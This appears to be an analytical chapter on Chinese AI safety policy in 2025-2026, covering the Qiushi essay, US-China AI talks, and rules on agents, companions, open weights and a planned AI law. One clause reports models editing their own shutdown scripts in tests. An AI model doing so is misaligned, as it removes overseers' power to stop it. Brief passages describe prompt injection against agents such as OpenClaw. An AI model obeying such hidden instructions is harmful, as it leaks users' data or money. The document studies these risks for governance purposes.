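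Chen's examples in September 2023 had been about influence on public opinion. The new danger was technical and much closer to what foreign safety researchers test for. But the threat Chen described was an attacker using a foreign power's model, rather than a model that nobody controls. Developing stronger Chinese models for defence would be a natural response to such attacks, and could increase the risk of a model escaping control.

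The essay appeared in the same week as an argument about the pace of AI development. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that powerful models might escape control and even cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to "pace the frontier". In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke notes that the heads of OpenAI and xAI gave the idea rare support, while China dismissed such talk as "fearmongering". *Global Times* called the proposal a Cold War tactic.

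Chinese suspicion stemmed from a report that Anthropic published in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. It argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models and that Chinese laboratories were using loopholes to catch up. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents the report as a call for Washington to slow China's AI development. When Anthropic later asked everyone to slow down, Chinese readers could reasonably suspect that it wanted to preserve an American lead.

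On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, TC260, a standards committee working under the CAC's guidance, released version 3.0 of its Framework, which includes examples of models evading control. The committee accepted much of the evidence behind the American warnings, while state media rejected the remedy. The remedy had little support in Washington either. Trump brushed off the warnings to protect the US lead over China, so each government was citing the other as a reason not to slow down.

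Confidence in the state's power over companies and networks is another source of Chinese scepticism, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). If a model went rogue, officials could cut its electricity, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. The Chinese government can act faster against a domestic company than most governments could, which would help with a model running in one data centre but much less with an open-weight model that people have downloaded around the world.

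### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay is signed Qing Yuan, with no post or institution given. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI, Qing Yuan turns to a danger described as "even more alarming". The essay says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

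An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve themselves. The Chinese phrase can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. The context supports the self-improvement sense, because earlier in the essay Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessments struggle to predict what they will be able to do. Gao Wen's team made a similar argument in 2021, and the Framework's third version contains a similar warning about self-improvement.

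Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi*'s standing makes it unlikely that its editors let the sentence through by accident. But the journal can publish a view its editors find acceptable without announcing a decision, and this article does not carry Xi's name or a minister's. It shows that a Party writer can now tell officials that AI could threaten human survival, but not that the Politburo has adopted that judgment.

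The essay's advice is much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan repeats the April 2025 formula on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave reasonable room for industrial experiments, and does not propose slowing development. The essay suggests that countries begin with less sensitive topics on which they can agree, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That is a sensible way to build trust between hostile governments, but it would postpone cooperation on the one danger that Qing Yuan says could end human life, and the essay does not explain why that danger can wait.

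### A plan and an organisation for the world

China made its main multilateral proposals at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published there, contains 13 proposals. Its safety provisions are more specific than any that Concordia AI found in the five-year plan, and include shared platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety tests, a system for exchanging information about threats, more research on interpretability, and safety guidelines for open-source communities.

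Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) explains why the document may achieve little. The conference, not the central government, issued the document, which does not name a ministry to carry it out. Mutual recognition would also require countries to agree on what a test measures, and even CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory were measuring different things.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, provisionally based in Shanghai. Its announced aims were cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating governance. The World AI Cooperation Organization was established in Shanghai in 2026. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join.

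Development comes first in those aims, and many of the countries China hopes to attract want the same. *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A government with no large model of its own may reasonably care more about access to computing power than about a model deceiving its testers. The organisation could still be useful for safety if it helped such countries assess the Chinese open-weight models they are likely to adopt.

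### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held one round of intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the planned second round of talks did not take place after Trump returned to office. The two governments discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese and American accounts of that meeting and the two that followed only partly overlap.

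| Meeting in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders agreed to start government talks on AI | Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" |
| Washington, September | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" |
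| Shenzhen, November | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI | Trump said the two agreed to "joint guardrails"; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed on human involvement in military decisions |

In May, Bessent said the United States wanted a protocol that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". According to the Fudan analysis, this turned the talks away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could share, such as criminals attacking banks. His description also left out loss of control, which involves no outside enemy. Bessent added that the United States was able to talk because it was ahead, which was unlikely to ease Chinese suspicions about guardrails.

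China and the United States held their first exchange on AI within trade negotiations in September, though the two governments had discussed AI before. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who mentioned AI in one sentence, after listing tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. Including AI in the trade talks gave it a place in regular, high-level meetings, but also tied it to bargaining over tariffs and made it dependent on officials whose expertise is in trade.

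Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses the term "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred term for AI, so it does not mean that the governments were discussing AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

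The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and started breaking into Chinese servers, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message with technical details could prevent retaliation. The published texts do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A government might also hesitate to admit, especially to its main rival, that a domestic company had lost control of a model.

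#### After the November meeting

The presidents met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries "should" coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article reports no agreement on AI and mentions neither the dialogue due that month nor the incident channel.

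The American version went further. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of decisions. It would also fit earlier Chinese statements, since in September a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations had urged caution on military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But China's account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. "Involvement" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer switched the system on.

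In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. China prefers to work through the United Nations and its new organisation in Shanghai, so bilateral talks are the main place where the two sides can reconcile their positions. New American restrictions on AI chips strained that relationship within days, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The Fudan analysts consider chips the most practical test of whether either side is sincere about AI talks, and by that test the autumn did not go well.

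### How seriously leaders take loss of control

One reading of these two years is that China's leaders have come to see loss of control over AI as a real danger. Both scientists who briefed the Politburo on AI have warned of it in public. Three months after the April 2025 session, Zheng Nanning said that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI also reports that Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, met Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of human extinction. Xi then raised the issue of human control of AI in Shanghai and again with Trump, and *Qiushi* wrote about human survival.

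Much of this is evidence of access to leaders rather than of what leaders believe. Nobody has published what Zheng told the Politburo, and the official summary of Chen's meeting does not list the risks discussed. The Shanghai speech and the request to Trump also had foreign audiences, and the *Qiushi* essay is about global governance. In documents that direct domestic work, leaders have asked for monitoring and emergency response but have been much vaguer about what the emergency might be.

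On the other reading, the leadership still puts deployment and national security first. The plan's AI targets are about output, the risks it lists are familiar, and the minister of state security worries about American models. State media also dismissed the idea of a slowdown. The objection is that a government can want more AI and still fear losing control of it. Under the same five-year plan, officials are to ensure "both development and security" and prepare for worst-case scenarios.

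The two readings lead to different predictions only when safety requires giving something up, for example when a leading Chinese company wants to release a model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities. None of these texts describes such a case or states what officials should do in one. The evidence therefore suggests that leaders want officials to watch for loss of control, but do not yet see it as a reason to give up any growth. Li Qiang spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, and *Qiushi* was still calling for them in November 2026, without defining one.

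## New rules on agents, companions and emergencies, and the debate over an AI law, 2025 to 2026

The leaders' speeches left ministries to decide what companies had to do, and from 2025 the ministries mostly did so one product at a time. They wrote binding rules for labels on synthetic content, ethics review and AI companions, but issued only guidance on agents and emergencies. In early December 2026, controls on AI exports were still a draft, and a general AI law had been promised but not enacted.

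| Measure | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | In force 1 September 2025 | Binds AI services and online platforms |
| Emergency response guidelines for AI | 2025 | Guidance |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | Law, but gives tasks to the state, not to companies |
| AI ethics review | Issued 2 April 2026 | Binds universities, institutes and companies |
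| Opinions on agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Instruct officials; few direct duties for companies |
| Companion services | In force 15 July 2026 | Binds providers |
| Security standard for agents | Ordered 27 June 2026, with 18 months for drafting | Mandatory once in force |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft of 16 October 2026 | None yet |
| AI law | Promised again on 3 November 2026 | None yet |

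### Labels, and a clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The CAC and three other bodies issued the labelling measures in March 2025. The deep synthesis rules already required a visible label on content that might mislead people. The new measures also require AI services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, stating that the content is synthetic and which company made it. When someone uploads the file, the platform reads the metadata and tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform marks the content as possibly synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a statement from the uploader, but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected synthetic.

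Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, so identifying AI-generated content then depends on detection. Users may also ask a service for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for it, and the service keeps a record for at least six months. The system therefore works well for people who do not mind being identified, but poorly against fraudsters who run open-weight models on their own computers.

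The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* summarises its AI clause as committing the state to better ethical norms, risk monitoring and assessment, and safety oversight. AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in the clause. It is useful to regulators, who can now cite a statute when they write their own AI rules.

### Companions

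On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, such as apps that offer a virtual friend. AI Safety in China compares them with the December draft and finds that the agencies softened several requirements but tightened those that protect children.

The draft applied to all humanlike AI, but the final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. A lonely teenager can still grow attached to a tutoring bot, so the rules' coverage will depend largely on whether officials classify products by how people use them or by how their makers describe them.

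The agencies also softened the duty to respond when a user talks about suicide. Under the draft, a staff member had to take over the conversation. Now the provider must take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Human takeover would have required trained staff around the clock, which a small company could hardly afford. But an adult who has named no emergency contact, or the wrong one, may now get little more than an automated message.

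The agencies banned virtual partners, virtual family members and other simulated intimate relationships for minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any companion service. Providers must offer separate modes for different age groups, whereas the draft had asked for only one mode. They may not generate content for minors that could encourage dangerous imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits. Providers can apply these rules only if they know a user's age.

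A week earlier, the CAC had also published draft rules on digital avatars, with comments due by 6 May. DLA Piper notes that the draft emphasizes protecting personal information.

### How a project passes ethics review

The 2022 guidance from the Party and State Council told institutions to review sensitive research but did not specify a procedure. MOST and nine other bodies set one out in 2023, in trial measures that covered all of science. On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures specifically for AI. The draft had asked for AI ethics committees only "where conditions permit", but the final measures require universities, research institutes and companies to have them and to have them review projects before work begins.

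Suppose a start-up wants to build an AI system that drives lorries around a chemical plant. The engineers first describe the project and its risks to the company's ethics committee, which can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. The start-up may instead pay an outside service centre for this review. The project would probably count as high-risk, since the 2023 measures list highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or health. High-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A service centre may carry out either review, but the final measures bar it from doing both for the same project. If the experts agree, work can start, and under the 2023 procedure the committee checks a listed project again at least every six months.

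Ethics review is more important than its reputation suggests. Unlike registration, it happens before work starts and covers research as well as products, so it can apply to a model that a laboratory does not release.

However, the company appoints the committee that judges its plans. The AI entries on the 2023 list concern influence on public opinion, strong effects on people's behaviour or emotions, and autonomous decisions in risky settings, so a general model that might help someone make a pathogen has no obvious place among them. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute are planning standards on how committees should assess risk, which could fill this gap. CAICT is also considering its own review centre, although its parent ministry leads the scheme.

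### The alarm over OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model operate a computer, where it can read mail, run programs and install plug-ins. Its mascot is a lobster, and Chinese users spoke of "raising lobsters". Concordia AI traces how official concern grew as the software spread:

- On 5 February 2026 MIIT's vulnerability database flagged "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
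- In mid-March the national emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned of malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and agents that misread what their users want.
- A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added the danger of spreading misinformation.

The manual's title passed a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the March warning more than 100,000 times. The emergency response centre then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal. Officials mostly treated OpenClaw as insecure software, which was reasonable because its best-documented failures were ordinary security failures with larger consequences.

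TC260 then published a broader, 90-page report on agents. It sorts 11 threats by whether they arise when an agent perceives, plans, remembers or acts, and matches each with countermeasures. For example, an agent that manages a landlord's correspondence could accept a forged email as real, choose a harmful response, store a false bank account number and send money to that account. AI Safety in China describes the report's focus as near-term: leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, both of which would help guard against loss of control.

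The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely, managing several agents that work together and grading their uses. AI Safety in China expects a general security framework to come first.

### The agent guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gives privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for acting. The official also cites the State Council's target for more than 70% of users to adopt agents and new smart devices by 2027. The opinions aim both to reduce these risks and to promote adoption. They identify 19 typical uses for agents,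 from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

#### Intervening, blocking and recovering

The Straits Times reported that the guidelines "require developers" to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The wording is weaker in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, where a passage on better tools for building agents calls for security software to be developed for these four purposes. The text sets no deadline, test or penalty.

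The four abilities are still a useful list. If a company's payment agent starts sending money to a fake supplier, a monitor has to detect it, someone has to pause the agent and cut its connection to the bank, and the company has to get its money back. Engineers can build the first three abilities, but recovery often depends on other people, since a bank may not reverse a transfer. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

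#### The user's final decision

The drafters also want developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make by itself. The payment agent, for example, might be allowed to sort invoices by itself and to pay a known supplier with the user's authorisation, while only the user could change a supplier's bank details. In every case, users keep the right to know what an agent has decided, and they have the final say.

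The principle is harder to apply when an agent works quickly. If an agent handles 600 invoices a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes five hours. The company bought the agent to save those hours, so the user will check a few invoices and approve the rest unseen. A right to the final decision protects people mainly when the agent stops for approval at the few decisions that matter, and the opinions leave developers and later standards to define those decisions.

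#### From opinions to a mandatory standard

Officials are to regulate agents according to where they are used. In sensitive fields and key industries, the CAC and the field's regulator will decide what agents may be used for, and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves. A developer can recall a cloud-based agent everywhere at once, but not an agent whose software people have copied.

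The opinions list "loss of operational control" among the risks to guard against, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find the more extreme scenarios unconvincing because they assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. This argument is fair for a well-run company, but less reassuring for OpenClaw users who gave an agent access to everything on their computer, or for models that have edited their own shutdown scripts in tests.

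Seven weeks later, the Standardization Administration of China ordered a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June. It is the first of 29 planned standards in the notice, and the others cover products such as heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. TC260 will manage the drafting under the CAC, and the drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national emergency response centre. They have 18 months, so the text is due around the end of 2027. Agents may look very different by then, but the standard is the clearest way the May principles could become tests that companies must pass.

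### AI as an emergency

China's revised national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, lists AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. It requires every level of government to prepare for such events, so the officials who handle floods and industrial accidents became, at least nominally, responsible for AI incidents too. In April 2025, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

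A standards body then issued guidelines on emergency response for AI. AI Safety in China says they lay procedural and organisational foundations but mention frontier risks only briefly. If a chatbot starts producing banned content or leaking personal data, the response is fairly clear: the provider takes it offline, preserves the records, informs the regulator and repairs the fault. But a provider could not by itself stop an agent that copies itself, since some of the servers holding the copies might belong to companies abroad. Such cases most need a government plan, and the guidelines give them little coverage.

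### Open weights and the export controls

Incidents are harder to respond to once a model's weights are public, and the leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains why this has suited China. Open release wins goodwill abroad, attracts investors and talent, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. It also lets others supply the computing power, which helps companies short of advanced chips.

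In early 2026 two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models and three risk levels based on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread. The highest level would cover models that pose a serious threat if malicious people obtain them. Liao and Zhang did not think open models needed urgent regulation yet, but warned that a jump in abilities could change this quickly. China had no adequate system for assessing such models, tracking their spread or finding backdoors in foreign ones.

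The government's first move, in July 2026, was to discuss with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI how to curb overseas access to their best models, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), citing Reuters. One option was to bar public release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce a "tiered governance" framework to manage the security risks of open models.

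On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's export control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. Across all fields, 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted, which means that companies may still export them if they follow the rules. The prohibited AI items include:

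- the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data"
- agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work
- design technology for certain advanced AI chips

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. This distinction makes sense for safety, since a developer keeps more control over a model behind an API, but the catalogue is meant to protect secrets and a technological lead. A model trained on ordinary web text that could help someone break into a power grid would not fall under either of the prohibitions on models and agents. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* calls the revision routine and not aimed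 at any country. That may be true, but officials would be likely to say so anyway about controls introduced during a trade dispute.

Analysts disagree about what the draft means for open models. CNAS saw a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for them, while AI Safety in China wrote that it was "not the end of open weight". The second view has better support so far. On 3 November an NDRC official said that China would keep encouraging open AI development under the new five-year plan. Chinese open models had reached 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8%, according to a study cited in ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The draft's effect on open models still depends largely on whether the ministries will treat uploading weights to a foreign website as an export, and for which models.

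### An AI law, promised and postponed

The State Council announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023. It kept the law on its agenda in 2024 but dropped it in 2025, when its legislative plan referred only to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts of the law, argued in two newspaper essays that China was changing its approach to AI legislation, not stalling. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang read the new wording as a turn towards updating many laws at once.

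In 2026 officials again spoke of AI legislation with more urgency. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's plan for the year called for faster work on AI legislation, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson referred to the "AI law" by name and promised to speed it up, according to TMTPost. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

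The November announcement therefore continued earlier discussion of a law, but it was more detailed. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the NDRC, promised faster legislation, regular reviews of existing rules, and safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and sandboxes for each industry. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. ifeng presents this as one of the world's most comprehensive safety frameworks, which is premature because the law has no published text. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the planned legislation as "basic" and "comprehensive" (基础性综合性), and notes that China still has no unified AI law.

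#### What the scholars propose

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) and Nanjing University have each drafted an AI law. Caixin also files its report under a Zhejiang University version, so there is probably a fourth draft.

| | CASS | CUPL | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 2023 | 2024 | April 2026 |
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
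| Most capable models | Special duties above a certain size; planned changes add extreme risks and agents | Special duties above a certain size; authors now also want a framework for extreme risks | A high-risk class that includes abilities which may cause systemic risk |
| Responsibility | Exemptions for open source | Exemptions for open source; authors want accountability for extreme risks | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users |

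Ng found several provisions relevant to frontier safety in the first two drafts. The CASS and CUPL scholars both went further in early 2026. The CASS scholars outlined a new version that would require foundation model developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread. The CUPL scholars wrote that as AI becomes more capable, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and called for technical safety standards, warning systems and emergency procedures.

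The Nanjing scholars would instead start from how AI is used. They would prohibit a few uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors and mass unlawful surveillance. Their high-risk class covers critical infrastructure, courts, hiring, finance and healthcare, along with systems capable of "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion" that may trigger systemic risk. A size threshold would catch a very capable model in internal testing more easily than a list of uses would. But size is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers make smaller models more capable.

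The drafts also differ on who is liable for harm. Suppose a logistics company uses an agent that another company built on an open-weight model, and the agent wipes a customer's records. Under the Nanjing draft, a court could ask whether the model's developer, the agent's provider or the logistics company had failed in its own duties. Under the other two, the developer might escape liability because the model was open. An exemption protects small developers who give their work away, but if it is too broad it also covers large companies whose best models are open, which are best able to test a model before release.

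#### One law or many rules?

In April 2026 state media published two articles opposing a single AI law, on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such fast-changing technology. The pace of recent rulemaking gives this view some support. The companion rules went from draft to force in about seven months, while the AI law has been in preparation for more than three years. Zhang Linghan adds that existing laws can cover much of what an AI law would address. The Road Traffic Safety Law, for example, could cover assisted driving, where lawmakers already understand accidents and insurance.

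The case for a national law rests on the limits of ministries' powers. Under Chinese law, ministry rules cannot create a new licence and can set only limited fines. Registration is formally a filing, even though it works like an approval. Regulators would need a law, or at least a State Council regulation, to forbid a company from training or releasing a dangerous model without permission. The State Council could issue such a regulation faster than the legislature could pass a comprehensive law, so this is more an argument for higher-ranking rules than for a comprehensive law. The case for a statute is stronger on liability, because courts need a common answer when a developer, a provider and a user blame each other.

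Chen Kun, the Nanjing draft's lead author, has proposed a compromise made up of a short basic law and three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI. This would answer much of the complaint about rigidity, since ministries could update the details. But ministries would also decide which models are too dangerous to release, so the basic law would need to give one ministry the power to stop a release and a deadline for writing the test of whether a model is too dangerous.
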